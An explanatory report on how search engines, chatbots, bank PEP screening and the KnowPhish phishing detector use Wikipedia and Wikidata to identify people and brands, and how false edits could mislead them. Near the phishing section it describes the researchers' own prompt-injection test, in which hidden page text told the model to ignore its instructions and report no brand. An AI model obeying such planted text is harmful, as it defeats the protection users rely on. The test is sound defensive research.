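# How AI systems use Wikipedia and Wikidata to check who is who, and who should pay for and protect them

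## What Wikipedia and Wikidata record, and what it means to check an identity

Wikipedia is a free encyclopedia that volunteers write in hundreds of languages and almost anyone may edit. Wikidata, its companion database, holds facts about people, companies, places and much else in a form that software can read. Both belong to the reference commons, the reference works that volunteers write and license for anyone to reuse. Search engines, chatbots and banks' screening software use them to work out who or what a name refers to and whether the facts claimed about it fit. In this report, an identity check means comparing a name, a record or a website with an entity (one particular person, organisation, place or thing), not checking a passport or password.

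Wikipedia dates from January 2001. By December 2025 it had more than 66 million articles in 342 languages (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026, *Wikipedia at 25*, Pew Research Center). Each language has its own edition, with its own editors and text. Wikidata opened in October 2012 as a single database for all the languages. At first it held the links between articles on the same subject in different editions, which each article had previously listed for itself. It soon held facts as well, and many of the summary boxes beside Wikipedia articles now draw on them. If an editor changes the name of a firm's chief executive in Wikidata, the name also changes on the pages that take it from there.

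That made Wikidata a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them. Google closed Freebase, its older open knowledge graph, in 2016 and worked with Wikidata's volunteers to move the data across. Wikidata was then the obvious choice for anyone who wanted a general-purpose graph free of charge.

### One item taken apart

Each Wikidata item is a page about one entity and has a permanent number, its QID. The English writer Douglas Adams, for example, is Q42. *Wikidata API*, a guide from Wikimedia Enterprise, uses his item as its sample entry. Wikimedia Enterprise is the service through which the Wikimedia Foundation supplies data to companies.

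| Part of the item | What it holds | In Q42 |
|---|---|---|
| QID | A number that stays the same in every language | Q42 |
| Label | The commonest name, language by language | Douglas Adams |
| Description | A short phrase that tells the entity from its namesakes | English science fiction writer and humorist (1952–2001) |
| Alias | Other names and spellings | Douglas Noël ADAMS (Esperanto) |
| Statement | One fact: a property joined to a value | occupation (P106): writer (Q36180) |
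| Sitelink | The page on the same subject in a Wikimedia project | The English Wikipedia and Wikiquote pages |

Wikidata stores information about an item in statements, which Library Carpentry, a set of lessons in data skills for librarians, defines as claims about the item. A statement may carry a reference to a source, but many have none. It may also carry qualifiers, such as the year for which a population figure holds, and it has a rank, so that editors can mark one value as preferred and another as known to be wrong. Contradictory values can appear together if each has its source. Wikidata's proposed verifiability policy uses Germany as an example: the database records what a given source, such as *The World Factbook*, gives as the country's population, not what the population is. A program that looks up a fact therefore gets what somebody published or, where the reference is missing,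 what an editor typed.

Two kinds of statement matter especially for identity. The first is the external identifier, which links the entity to its record in another database, such as a library's authority file, IMDb or Instagram. Wikidata has nearly 10,000 kinds of external identifier, according to TechRadar's *Wikidata's next leap*, an article by a product manager at Wikimedia Deutschland, the German Wikimedia association. If Q42 lists both a library number and an IMDb number, a program can conclude that the two records concern the same man, even though neither database mentions the other.

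The second kind is the property "official website" (P856). The software requires only that its value be a web address. On most items anyone can add or replace the address, just as they could correct a birthplace. The item's edit history, which is public and complete, protects the value. On 9 December 2025, for example, someone set the Dutch description of Q42 to "Engelse schrijver (1952–2001)", and the history shows the edit, its time and the previous version.

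### Three questions inside one check

"Verifying" an entity can mean finding out which entity a name refers to, whether that entity exists and the record describes it correctly, or whether a website or account belongs to it. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

In an invented example, two women share the name Ruth Calder. The elder, born in 1958, is a hydrologist with Wikipedia articles in two languages. The younger, born in 1984, runs a small software firm that no newspaper has covered, and her Wikidata item cites only the firm's own website. A newsroom's software receives an email signed "Ruth Calder". The sender offers to comment on a flood, mentions that she has advised the government on river defences, and links to a personal website.

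The software has to work out which Ruth Calder is meant. Wikidata items can share a label, as the singer Elvis Presley (Q303) and his self-titled album (Q610926) do, but two items can't have both the same label and the same description. The software compares the words around the name with the candidates' descriptions and occupations, and settles on the hydrologist. Researchers call this task entity linking, or reconciliation when the names are in the rows of a dataset instead of in running text. An editor who notices that the two women could be confused can add the property "different from" (P1889) to each item, with the other woman as its value. But the sender supplied all the clues, and an impostor would mention river defences to make the software choose the hydrologist.

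The step also assumes that editors agree on where one entity ends and the next begins. *Wikidata as Semantic Infrastructure*, a scholarly paper on the project's history, points out that linking articles in two language editions amounts to stating that their subjects are identical. English Wikipedia separates Tibet, the region, from the Tibet Autonomous Region, the political unit, and other editions draw the line elsewhere. Such differences are no problem for Ruth Calder, but they can be a serious one for a company that has merged, split and kept its old name.

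Next, the software checks whether the hydrologist exists and whether the record describes her correctly. It reads the statements on her item and follows their references to a university, a newspaper and a library catalogue, which agree because each organisation separately had reason to write about her. If the item doesn't mention advising the government, that proves little, since volunteers fill in what interests them. The younger Calder's item agrees with her firm's website in every detail because an editor copied it from there, so software that treats the two as separate sources is counting one source twice.

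Last, the software checks whether the personal website is the hydrologist's by comparing the link in the email with the "official website" value on her item. A match is some evidence, but it is only as reliable as the most recent edit to that value, which an impostor could have made before sending the email. The date of the edit, its reference and a link from the university's own pages to the same address would all strengthen the case. A mismatch is even weaker evidence, because people change websites and many items list none. If the software had picked the wrong Calder at the start, it would have compared the link with a software firm's address and might have thrown away a genuine email. Even if the website is certainly hers, someone else may have sent the message.

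### What each project demands before it admits an entry

The younger Calder has a Wikidata item and no Wikipedia article, and the two projects' rules make that combination ordinary.

Under Wikipedia's notability guideline, a topic, famous or not, is presumed to merit an article if reliable, independent sources have covered it in significant depth or if it meets special criteria for its field. Editors may still cover a qualifying topic in a related article instead of giving it its own page. Under the stricter sourcing policy for biographies of living persons, editors should avoid self-published sources, and should not use court records to support claims about a person or cite public records that include details such as a date of birth or home address. These rules are meant to protect privacy and ensure fairness, but they also prevent editors from using some of the documents that would best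 distinguish two people with the same name.

Wikidata's inclusion rules are much looser than Wikipedia's. Under Wikidata's *Help:Items*, an item needs to meet only one of three conditions. It can have a corresponding page on Wikipedia or another Wikimedia site, represent a clearly identifiable entity described by "serious and publicly available references", or fill a structural need, meaning that other items require it. For example, a company's item may need an item for its founder so that the "founded by" statement has something to link to. Subjects with a Wikipedia article meet the first condition, so nearly all of them have Wikidata items, but many Wikidata items have no Wikipedia article.

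The definition of a serious reference matters, and Wikidata has a proposed verifiability policy that addresses it, but the community has never adopted the policy. The proposal would treat the web pages of companies and organisations as often reliable, and would accept self-published pages as sources for statements about their own authors if the content is not self-serving. It would also require a source for nearly every statement and allow unsourced ones to be removed.

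Notabilias' *A Wikidata entry is not a Wikipedia article* (2026) describes a company founder who believed he was on Wikipedia because Google showed a panel with his photograph, title and a short biography. He had no article in any language. The panel drew on a Wikidata item whose only source was his company's website. This is one anecdote about an unnamed client, told by a firm that makes its living from such clients, so it cannot show how common the pattern is. The mechanism does follow from the rules, though, and the firm's estimate that an agency can build an item for almost anyone in an afternoon is believable.

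Some of Wikidata's editors think its notability policy is outdated. Editors drafted it in 2013, when the database was a few months old, and at the turn of 2026 they opened a discussion on reforming it, which Wikidata (2026) announced in its weekly summary. In late November 2026, Everything-PR's *How Do Brands Get a Wikidata Entry?* (2026), a guide for the public relations trade, still listed the same three conditions and advised readers to check the current wording before creating an item. Only administrators, who are experienced volunteers with extra powers, can delete an item.

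### Who does the work, and how many they are

Volunteers write Wikipedia and Wikidata and decide what stays. Some act as patrollers, who review recent edits and revert, or undo, the bad ones, with help from bots that catch the cruder vandalism. The Wikimedia Foundation, a US nonprofit funded mainly by donations, hosts the sites but does not write their content. Wikimedia Deutschland develops the software that Wikidata runs on. Google, the Allen Institute for AI and the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation together gave €1.3 million for Wikidata's creation.

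Wikidata had 120,801,907 items in early 2026, according to Wikipedia's statistics page, and by October it held more than 123 million entries of all types, including properties and dictionary words. Many entries describe things other than people or firms, including tens of millions of scholarly articles. Engineers moved the article records to a separate query service in May 2025, and Wikimedia Enterprise counts a little over 70 million items in the main graph that remains.

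Wikidata has far fewer contributors than Wikipedia. Seets and colleagues report more than 600,000 active users on Wikipedia, meaning account holders who made at least one edit in the previous 30 days. For Wikidata, the Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of civic technology projects, gives 25,203 recent contributors and 117.5 million items as of May 2025. That is about 4,700 items per Wikidata contributor, compared with about 110 articles per active Wikipedia user. The two counts may define contributors slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Wikidata also has about as many edits to check as Wikipedia, since it receives nearly 500,000 a day and Wikipedia averages 5.7 a second.

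Those raw figures overstate the burden somewhat. Bots imported much of Wikidata from other databases, and a catalogue number that came from a library's own file rarely needs rechecking. The burden is heaviest for items that were not imported and that nobody watches, such as the one for the younger Ruth Calder.

### Two licences and three routes into AI systems

Wikipedia publishes its text under the CC BY-SA licence, which lets anyone reuse it, even commercially, if they credit the source and release adapted versions on the same terms. Wikidata publishes its facts under CC0, which waives all rights, so anyone can use them for any purpose without crediting Wikidata.

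The content reaches AI systems by three routes. The first is training, in which developers feed Wikipedia's text to language models. The models keep no link back to the article. If a volunteer corrects a biography the day after the developers collected their copy, a model trained on that copy learns only the old version.

The second route is retrieval, in which a system fetches outside text when it answers a question. It may find a Wikipedia article through a search engine, and Wikipedia is among the top sources mentioned in Google's results. The system can then cite the page, and a reader can open it and look at its edit history.

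In a direct lookup, a program sends Wikidata a QID and gets back that item's labels, statements and references instead of prose. The developer Daniel Erenrich has built this into LangChain, a toolkit for making AI agents, so that an agent can fetch single facts while it works. To help agents find a QID they don't know, Wikimedia Deutschland and two partner companies released the Wikidata Embedding Project in October 2025. It converts items into lists of numbers that are closer together when the items have similar meanings, which lets a program search in plain language.

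Lookup passes on both errors and corrections faster than the other routes. If a program reads the live database, a false value reaches it as soon as an editor saves it and disappears as soon as a patroller reverts it. Many reusers work from a stored copy instead. A free Wikimedia Enterprise account includes a fresh download of the main graph once a month, so a false value that lasted ten minutes on the site can, if the copy included it, remain in a product for weeks.

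## Bank checks and phishing filters that look names up in Wikidata

In most countries, rules against money laundering require banks to make extra checks on politically exposed persons (PEPs), meaning people who hold prominent public office, and on their close relatives and associates. Public office can bring opportunities for corruption, for example when a minister awards contracts or controls a budget. The label is not an accusation. According to *Politically exposed persons*, a guide by OpenSanctions, a company that sells data on PEPs, the bank has to understand where the customer's money comes from, which in practice means asking more questions, not refusing the customer.

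Before it can ask them, the bank has to know who holds office, and no complete list exists. Countries differ on which jobs count, and most keep no official database of PEPs, though Brazil and Uruguay do. Elsewhere, someone has to collect the names from parliament websites, rolls of mayors and registers of officials' assets. OpenSanctions combines more than 200 such sources. The largest is Wikidata, with 371,641 records, compared with 119,886 from Brazil's official list. Some records describe offices, so the figures are not counts of people. Businesses pay OpenSanctions for a licence to use the combined data, while Wikidata's CC0 terms let the company use the volunteers' data for free.

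### From an office to its holder

The crawler, the program that collects these records from Wikidata, starts with a set of Wikidata items for positions such as "member of the German Bundestag", which OpenSanctions' staff maintain. It then looks for people whose items list one of those positions in a "position held" statement (P39).

Like the company's other crawlers, it turns what it finds into three kinds of linked records. OpenSanctions' *Developing crawlers for Politically Exposed Persons (PEPs)* defines these as the person, the position and the "occupancy", which is the period for which the person held the position. A woman who was a mayor and then a senator gets one person record, two position records and two occupancy records. A bank can see which office makes her a PEP, in which country, and how long she held it.

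The dates come from qualifiers on the Wikidata statement, and they determine how long she stays on the list. Under OpenSanctions' *How we represent political office-holders*, people who held national office remain PEPs for 20 years after leaving it, and most others for five. *Editing Wikidata*, the company's volunteer guide on EveryPolitician, a public website that displays the same data, instead gives former heads of government 50 years. If Wikidata has no end date, the software marks the person's status as unknown and can keep the record for 40 years from the date they took office.

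Staff also decide which offices make someone a PEP. OpenSanctions says, for example, that an adviser to Russia's president is a PEP but the president of a water polo club isn't. A newly found office normally goes into the data before a person classifies it. The head of a new ministry therefore appears without delay, but so do people who don't belong there. One user found that the list treated a post at a broadcaster as political.

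Wikidata items can name a person's spouse, children, siblings and associates. OpenSanctions imports these connections recursively, so it follows a politician's relatives to their own connections too. It cites guidance from the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. It labels each relative "relative or close associate" and lists no office for them. The company found the results surprisingly detailed for Donald Trump and Angela Merkel, probably because many editors take an interest in their families. For a deputy minister in a country with few Wikidata editors, the same import may return nobody, and the bank cannot tell whether the minister has no family or Wikidata is missing the information.

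Old records cause the opposite problem, because a dead politician's name can match a living customer's. When OpenSanctions uses Wikidata to add detail to its profiles, it removes anyone who was born before 1900 or died before 2000. OpenSanctions (2026) told customers that stricter import filters, starting on 16 March, would also remove about 3,000 PEPs from the wider database, including some long-dead historical figures.

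### QIDs for people but not for companies

The same politician can appear in a parliament's list, in Wikidata and on a sanctions list. OpenSanctions compares each new record with the ones it already has, and an analyst decides whether to merge them, usually within 12 to 72 hours. If the person has a Wikidata item, the merged record uses that item's QID as its identifier instead of a random code. OpenSanctions eventually wants every person in its database to have a QID, according to its *Identifiers and de-duplication*. Many other projects rely on a public reconciliation service for this matching, but it failed in spring 2026.

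The QID is attractive because Wikidata has one item for Vladimir Putin, Q7747, with his name in dozens of alphabets, and editors would soon remove a duplicate. It is less reliable for a provincial councillor, whom two editors might enter separately. A wrong match also does more harm than a missing one, because it can give one person another's office and family. This is presumably why the company leaves the decision to an analyst.

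OpenSanctions also adds data to Wikidata. When a person in an official source has no Wikidata link, a tool shows OpenSanctions staff the most likely items, and they can confirm one, reject them all or create a new item. OpenSanctions' *Wikidata* explains that the tool then prepares a batch of edits adding missing birth dates, citizenships or offices, and a person reviews the batch before running it. Each added statement cites the original source. Without that reference, a reader could mistake the Wikidata entry for independent confirmation of the OpenSanctions record it came from.

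OpenSanctions matches its company records to specialised databases such as OpenCorporates instead of Wikidata. An encyclopedia describes a corporation as the public knows it, for instance as "a large Russian oil company", but sanctions apply to legal entities. The oil company may consist of hundreds or thousands of these, and a bank needs to know which one is opening the account.

### PoliLoom, or filling the gaps with a language model

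According to OpenSanctions' *Wikidata contains many gaps in its political data*, politicians from smaller or less digitally documented countries often have incomplete Wikidata items. Basic facts such as a birth date may already be in a Wikipedia article, but as prose that a crawler can't use. In March 2026, OpenSanctions introduced PoliLoom, a web tool for filling these gaps in Wikidata itself. A language model proposes facts, and a person decides whether to accept each one.

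The tool works through a politician in four steps:

1. It loads Wikidata's full download and chooses which Wikipedia articles about the person to read. There may be dozens, so it picks the three likeliest languages from the person's citizenship, the languages of that country and the size of each edition.
2. The language model reads the articles and proposes birth dates, birthplaces, citizenships and offices, with the passages that support them.
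3. A search program looks for the Wikidata item that matches each proposed office or place, so that "mayor" of a particular French village becomes a QID.
4. A volunteer sees the proposal on the left and the source on the right, with the passage highlighted, and accepts or rejects it. Accepted facts go to Wikidata from the volunteer's own account. The tool remembers rejected ones, so that it won't propose them again.

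The reviewer checks that the article supports the fact but not whether the article is right, so a false birth date in Wikipedia could pass through an honest review into Wikidata and on to a bank. Volunteers can now also paste in a link to a government gazette or parliament website, which the tool processes in the same way. If it finds the same date in both places, it attaches both as references. The two references corroborate each other unless the Wikipedia editor took the date from the government page, in which case one source counts twice, as with the younger Ruth Calder and her firm's website.

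*PoliLoom*, the developer's running log of the project, reports a flaw in an early version of the software. It showed reviewers only the dates of an existing office, so rejecting a wrong date could also have deleted the party and electoral district. The developer noticed this during testing and rebuilt the software to show everything.

Volunteers found other faults after the launch. Where an article gave a birth year as "1972/1973", the model tended to propose 1972. It often suggested offices too vague to be useful, such as "mayor" without a place. It also cited a short description that Wikipedia hides on its desktop pages, so the reviewer couldn't find the evidence in the article. The developer found that 92,201 of the 242,813 positions in Wikidata had no country, though one volunteer pointed out that the count probably includes general classes such as "mayor", which shouldn't have one.

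### One missing office and two false ones

Suppose a man becomes deputy energy minister in a country whose ministries publish no list of their officials. His Wikidata item has his birth date and party, but nobody has added a "position held" statement. According to the EveryPolitician guide, he will be missing from OpenSanctions' data unless another of its sources includes him. His bank searches for his name, finds nothing and treats him as an ordinary customer, with no sign that a record is missing. PoliLoom could help supply the missing statement if a Wikipedia article mentions his job and a volunteer who reads the language opens his page. Otherwise, the bank depends on asking him whether he holds office.

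A new ministry may be in the data for some time before staff label it as national government, and a bank that requires that label would miss the new minister. OpenSanctions' *Using PEP data* therefore advises clients to exclude the labels they don't want, such as municipal office, instead of requiring the ones they do.

Adding a false office has a different effect. If somebody added "position held: member of parliament", with a start date in 2024, to the item of the younger Ruth Calder, who runs a small software firm, the next run of the crawler would import her because the office is on the curated list. The published rules check that the item describes a human, that the office counts and that the dates fall within the limits. They don't compare the entry with the parliament's own list of members, even for parliaments whose lists OpenSanctions imports separately. Judging from the documentation,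 the false entry would reach customers unless an analyst noticed it, which might happen if one were asked to merge her record with another.

How long the error would last depends mostly on Wikidata's patrollers. According to EveryPolitician's *Methodology*, an edit usually takes a few days to reach the site, and the correction would have to go through the same process. A bank with its own copy of the data would add a further delay. Meanwhile, Calder would face questions about her wealth that she couldn't make sense of, and her husband might too if her item names him.

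A corrupt official would instead want an edit that makes the crawler drop him. A false end date in 2004 for our deputy minister's office would do this, because the 20-year period would have run out. A sitting member of parliament has some protection, since the parliament's list would still supply a current office, but a deputy minister whom no official list includes has none. The weakness matters even if nobody has exploited it, because a removal is harder to notice than an invented office when the only person who sees the effect is the one who benefits.

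Some records are wrong even though nobody made a false edit. For a time, EveryPolitician showed Flemish ministers as office-holders of the Netherlands. Wikidata's item for Flanders in the wider historical sense lists three countries, Belgium, France and the Netherlands. That describes the region reasonably well but doesn't show which government a minister belongs to. A user spotted the mistake, and a developer wrote a change to stop the software inferring an office's country from a region that spans several countries.

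The largest error that OpenSanctions has reported in its use of these data came from its own release of 16 March 2026, which gave about 230,000 records wrong Wikipedia links. The links on Wikidata were correct. OpenSanctions promised in *Wikidata wikipediaUrl and us_sam_exclusions updates* (2026) to correct about 10,000 records a day to avoid overloading its customers' systems, which would take a little over three weeks.

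Records with few details cause a less obvious problem. Sanctions lists often include birth dates and passport numbers because governments publish them for screening. Parliaments publish lists to tell citizens who represents them, and most give little beyond a name and an office. When a customer asked about this in *Is there a way to improve/enrich the PEP data quality?*, a thread on the company's forum, staff confirmed that it was a known limitation. A bank with only a name to go on will flag people who merely share it, and these could easily include the elder Ruth Calder, the hydrologist.

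### How KnowPhish builds a list of brands

A phishing filter has to determine whether a web page belongs to the company it appears to come from. Li, Huang and colleagues, from the National University of Singapore and the security firm NCS, built one that gets its information about companies largely from Wikidata and described it in *KnowPhish* (2024).

Their filter is a reference-based detector. A phishing page has to look like a known brand, or nobody would type a password into it, but it can't use that brand's own web domain. The detector therefore holds a list of brands with their logos and legitimate domains. If a page presents itself as a brand but its domain isn't listed for that brand, the detector classifies it as phishing. If the detector recognises no brand, it lets the page through.

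Detection therefore depends on the list of brands. Two earlier detectors, Phishpedia and PhishIntention, used a hand-compiled list of 277 brands, and such a list soon goes out of date. Li and colleagues compared two collections of phishing pages from different years and sources, and found that only 118 of the 391 brands in the later one had appeared in the earlier. The industries had hardly changed, however. Banks, telecoms firms, postal services and a few others made up most of the targets in both. So the team collected the brands of whole industries from Wikidata, rather than waiting for each one to be targeted.

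The construction ran as follows:

1. The program took every item that Wikidata classes as belonging to a high-risk industry, such as "bank", including subclasses. The National Bank of Costa Rica, for example, is only a "state bank" on Wikidata, so a search for banks alone would have missed it.
2. It added items from general classes such as "business", but only if their domains ranked high enough in Tranco, a public ranking of popular websites. This brought in Singtel, a Singapore telecoms company that Wikidata did not class as one.
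3. For each brand it copied the logo, the "official website" value and the names in all languages.
4. It gathered more logos from the brand's own site and from Google's image search, and more domains from Whois, the public record of who registered a domain. A domain in the Tranco list with the same registered owner counted as the brand's own.
5. It let parent companies and subsidiaries share domains, so that a Meta logo on facebook.com would not set off an alarm.

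The program produced a list of about 20,000 brands without anyone having to choose them, so the team could rebuild the list whenever it liked.

OpenSanctions rejects Wikidata's company entries because they don't clearly separate a company's legal entities, but that looseness helps in detecting phishing. Someone who receives a fake parcel notice thinks of "the post office" and doesn't know which of its legal entities runs the website, so a phishing filter should identify the company as the public knows it.

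### How the detector judges a page, and how well it did

The team also built a detector to go with the list. A language model, GPT-3.5 in the main tests, reads the page's code and address and writes a short summary, including the brand the page appears to represent. A second, smaller model decides whether the page is trying to obtain a login, either directly or through a button that leads to one. If it isn't, the page passes. Otherwise, image software looks for a known logo. If it finds none, the program searches the Wikidata labels for an exact match to the brand name in the summary. The labels' many languages and short forms help here, since a model may write "DBS" or "DBS Bank" for the same Singapore bank. Finally, the program compares the domains.

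The main test used 5,000 phishing pages and 5,000 ordinary ones. The table compares the new list and detector with Phishpedia, which uses a handmade list, and with DynaPhish, which looks up brands on the web as it encounters them.

| Detector | Brand list | Phishing pages caught | Share of alarms that were right | Seconds per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishpedia | 277 brands, by hand | 40.2% | 99.2% | 0.25 |
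| Phishpedia | DynaPhish | 37.2% | 89.5% | 10.92 |
| Phishpedia | KnowPhish | 72.8% | 98.3% | 0.22 |
| KnowPhish's own | KnowPhish | 86.9% | 97.8% | 2.02 |

The first and third rows give the clearest evidence of Wikidata's value, because only the list differs between them, and the longer list caught nearly twice as many pages. The DynaPhish figures need more caution, because the team tested all systems on static copies of pages, which disabled a part of DynaPhish that interacts with live sites, and because both DynaPhish and KnowPhish started from an empty list.

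Half the pages in that test were phishing, a far higher share than in ordinary browsing. A second test used 10,000 pages from web traffic in Singapore. The new detector raised 699 alarms, of which 681 were right, while Phishpedia with its handmade list raised 54, of which 17 were right. The new detector therefore raised false alarms on at most about 0.2% of the harmless pages. If one page in a thousand were phishing, that rate would still mean roughly two false alarms for every real catch, which would be awkward for a filter that blocks pages without asking.

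GPT-4 recognised slightly more brands than GPT-3.5 but caught no more phishing, partly because some of the brands it recognised were not on the list. Both models are long out of date, and a current one would read pages far better. But even a model that always found the right name would let a phishing page through if that name was not on the list.

The team also attacked its own system by hiding a line in the code that told the model to ignore its instructions and report no brand. The share of correct brand names fell from 81% to 55.5%, and a hardened prompt raised it only to 63.5%. The logo check works separately, so an attacker would have to defeat that too.

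### A missing brand and a planted website

The detector missed 655 phishing pages in the main test. Li and colleagues examined failures by hand and traced just over 100 of the misses to gaps in the brand list. Bank Promerica and Minnesota's unemployment insurance scheme, for example, had no Wikidata item that the program could find, so it had nothing to compare the fake pages with. Wikidata's volunteers had broken no rule, since nobody had undertaken to enter every bank, but people who typed their passwords into those pages would have been harmed.

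A missing domain can instead make the detector flag a real site as phishing. This happens if a bank moves its login page to a new address and neither Wikidata nor Whois links that address to the bank. Missing domains caused about 42 of the 97 false alarms. Whois is of limited help, because it showed the owner of at most 27% of the domains in the Tranco ranking. Under the published rules, a brand whose Wikidata item lists no official website would fare worst, because every genuine page could count as an imitation. This outcome is inferred, and domains shared with a parent company might prevent it.

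A false value is more dangerous. An attacker could add a second official website to a bank's item, pointing to a page the attacker controls. The team foresaw this and checked each address against blacklists of known phishing sites, such as Google Safe Browsing, before adding it. The check would stop only addresses that somebody had already reported, so it would miss a domain that the attacker had registered the week before and never used.

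The published steps imply what would happen next, though nobody has reported such an attack. The new domain would be listed with the bank's legitimate ones, and the filter would accept the attacker's page as genuine. Because related companies share domains, the new domain would also count as legitimate for the bank's parent or subsidiary, if they were on the list. KnowPhish works from a stored copy, so the domain could stay on the list until the next rebuild even if a patroller reverted the edit within minutes.

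This edit would not affect whether OpenSanctions' crawler lists someone as a PEP, because websites play no part in that decision. But neither system, as published, checks how old an edit is or whether its reference supports it. A rule to ignore any official website that changed in the past month would be easy to add to KnowPhish and would stop most malicious edits that are soon reverted. It would also delay genuine changes of web address, which would cause some false alarms.

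To fill the gaps, Li and colleagues suggested adding the World Intellectual Property Organization's Global Brand Database, a collection of trademark records, or relying on what language models remember about brands, alone or with a web search. In 2025, several of the same researchers presented PhishAgent, which builds on the last idea. It combines a stored brand list with online searches, so it may still be able to check a brand that is missing from the list. Live search finds new firms sooner than Wikidata's editors add them, but it takes time for each page and makes the detector rely partly on search rankings, which scammers also try to influence.

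### What the official registers leave out

Both systems rely on facts kept by volunteers, though public authorities keep some of the same facts. A company register records the legal entities of one country or state, with their numbers, addresses and usually their directors. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies a legal entity in financial transactions worldwide. Issuers check each applicant against a register or similar documents, holders are supposed to renew the code every year, and many records also name the parent company.

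| Source | What it identifies | What it leaves out | Who can change an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | People, offices, brands and much else | Whatever no editor has added; most subsidiaries | Almost anyone |
| Company register | Legal entities in one jurisdiction | Brands, logos, public offices | The company, through a filing |
| LEI | Legal entities that have applied for a code | Firms that never applied; websites; politicians | The issuing organisation, on the holder's request |
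| A parliament's list | Its own members | Relatives, other offices, often birth dates | The parliament's staff |

For the oil company with a thousand subsidiaries, a register number or an LEI is better than a QID because it identifies the exact entity that a sanction names, and strangers can't edit it. But official entries aren't always verified. Until 2024, Britain's Companies House had little power to question what firms filed, and false directors and addresses got onto the register.

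Neither kind of register would help much with bank checks or phishing filters. A company register doesn't record who is deputy energy minister, and the LEI covers private individuals only when they act in business. A phishing filter needs to connect a legal entity to its public logo and web address, which these records normally don't do. A trademark database has the logo but not a dependable list of the owner's websites. Domain registration records might link a website to its owner, unless the owner has hidden that information.

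Official lists are stronger sources for parliaments because each one names every member and its publisher has a reason to keep it current, so OpenSanctions uses them wherever it can. But a bank with customers from forty countries would need forty lists, in different languages and formats, and would have to repair its software whenever a new government redesigned its website. MySociety, the British charity that created the original EveryPolitician, paused the project in 2019 because grants could not sustain that kind of work. OpenSanctions' volunteers now do part of it in five-minute sessions on PoliLoom, and paying customers receive the result with the next update.

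## Search engines and chatbots that answer "who is this?"

OpenSanctions and the KnowPhish team published how their programs use Wikidata, so an outsider can work out what one wrong Wikidata statement would do to a bank's list or a phishing filter. Google publishes much less about how its search engine decides whom a name refers to, and the companies behind chatbots publish less still. Yet far more people type names into these services and rely on the answers, mostly without thinking of it as checking anything.

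### From a name to one entity

Google launched its Knowledge Graph in 2012, and by its own count the graph held more than 500 billion facts about five billion entities by 2020. When a search matches one of those entities, the results may include a knowledge panel, a box with a title, a short summary, a picture, some key facts and links to the official website and social profiles. To show a panel, Google has to decide that the search refers to that entity and not to another with the same name.

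A typical entity-linking program fetches every entity that has the name as a label or alias. It compares these candidates with the surrounding words and also scores them on how often people mean each one when they use the name. Wikipedia is useful for the scoring because its editors have linked names in their text to articles many millions of times, and each link records a person's decision about who or what a name means. Researchers have trained linking programs on these links for about two decades.

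A search box gives such a program little information. "Ruth Calder flood" points to the hydrologist from the earlier example, but given only "Ruth Calder" and no other clue, a program will tend to favour whichever woman has the larger record.

A chatbot usually chooses between two people with the same name somewhere in the course of answering, as the language model reads the question, possibly searches the web, reads part of the results and writes a reply. There is usually no separate decision that anyone could inspect. In *What Drives AI Citations*, Chen and Koudas (2026) studied part of this process by sending 651 questions about American home internet to a small model available through ChatGPT's public developer interface and recording its searches. The model split each question into about four searches and kept 43% of the user's words. In 28% of the searches, it added a brand that the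 user hadn't named. It put a brand's name into its searches in 67% of cases when it already associated the brand with the question, and in 11% otherwise.

Their questions were about companies, not people. If models treat people the same way, a model that had learned about the hydrologist in training might search for "Ruth Calder hydrologist" when a user asked about the software firm's owner. Every page it found would then fit a choice it had made before reading anything.

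### What the companies have documented

When Google introduced the Knowledge Graph, it named Freebase, Wikipedia and the CIA's *World Factbook* as public sources. Only Wikipedia is still running. Google has since closed Freebase, and the CIA discontinued the *Factbook* on 4 February 2026, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Is Losing A Knowledge Graph Source* (2026) reported.

In a 2020 account, Google called Wikipedia "a commonly-cited source" among hundreds. According to its help page on the Knowledge Graph, Google also licenses data such as sports scores, stock prices and weather forecasts, and receives facts directly from content owners. A person or firm with a knowledge panel can claim it and suggest changes. Google does not mention Wikidata in either account.

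There are good reasons to think that Google uses Wikidata. Google helped move Freebase's data there, and Wikidata's volunteers record Google's identifiers on their items, so anyone can match an item with its entry in Google's Knowledge Graph. But a match doesn't show whether Google took a fact from Wikidata or Wikidata took it from Google. For other evidence, the public has to rely on search marketers, who watch Google's knowledge panels from outside and sell advice on getting one.

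Search Engine Land's *The entity SEO fix that separated two Danny Goodwins* gives a count of the web addresses that a marketing database had identified as reference sources for 7.7 million entities. Wikipedia and Wikidata together made up 12.15% of 1.5 million addresses. The database leans towards companies and entrepreneurs, many of whom have no Wikipedia article, so the share for politicians or musicians could be quite different. The count also gives every address equal weight, but Google may trust one Wikipedia article more than fifty company profiles.

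BlitzMetrics' *How a Wikidata Fix Restored Dylan Haugen's Knowledge Panel* is weaker evidence. The panel returned after someone repaired the Wikidata item, but the same campaign also put matching code on Haugen's website and was republishing more than 260 of his videos. Google could have responded to any of these changes, or its systems could have restored the panel on their own.

Apple and Amazon have disclosed their assistants' sources mainly in the answers users see and hear. Siri has shown passages credited to Wikipedia, and Alexa reads out some answers with the words "according to Wikipedia". In 2022, Amazon researchers published a program that links names in text to Wikidata items, and reported that the company had run it on very large collections of web pages. None of this shows how much of either company's knowledge graph comes from Wikidata. The false edits that later turned up in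 Siri's answers are better evidence of the connection than Apple's publications.

OpenAI reported in 2020 that English Wikipedia made up 3% of the text it used to train GPT-3, although it was only about 0.6% of the text collected, because the company showed the model Wikipedia more often than ordinary web pages. In 2023, Meta reported a figure of 4.5% for its first Llama model. Those models are long obsolete, and the leading American AI laboratories no longer publish such breakdowns. Some AI companies pay for a faster supply of Wikimedia data, but that doesn't show how the data affects a chatbot's answers.

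### Connecting a chatbot to Wikidata

Developers can let a model look facts up instead of relying on its memory. The Wikimedia Foundation released a Wikipedia plugin for ChatGPT in 2023, and Daniel Erenrich's Wikidata tool for LangChain followed. In *Wikidata & AI, together again*, Erenrich tested his tool by asking which of the two universities attended by the author of the book *I Am a Strange Loop* is older. ChatGPT looked up the book, found its author, Douglas Hofstadter, then his universities, and correctly chose the University of Oregon, founded in 1876, over Stanford, founded in 1885.

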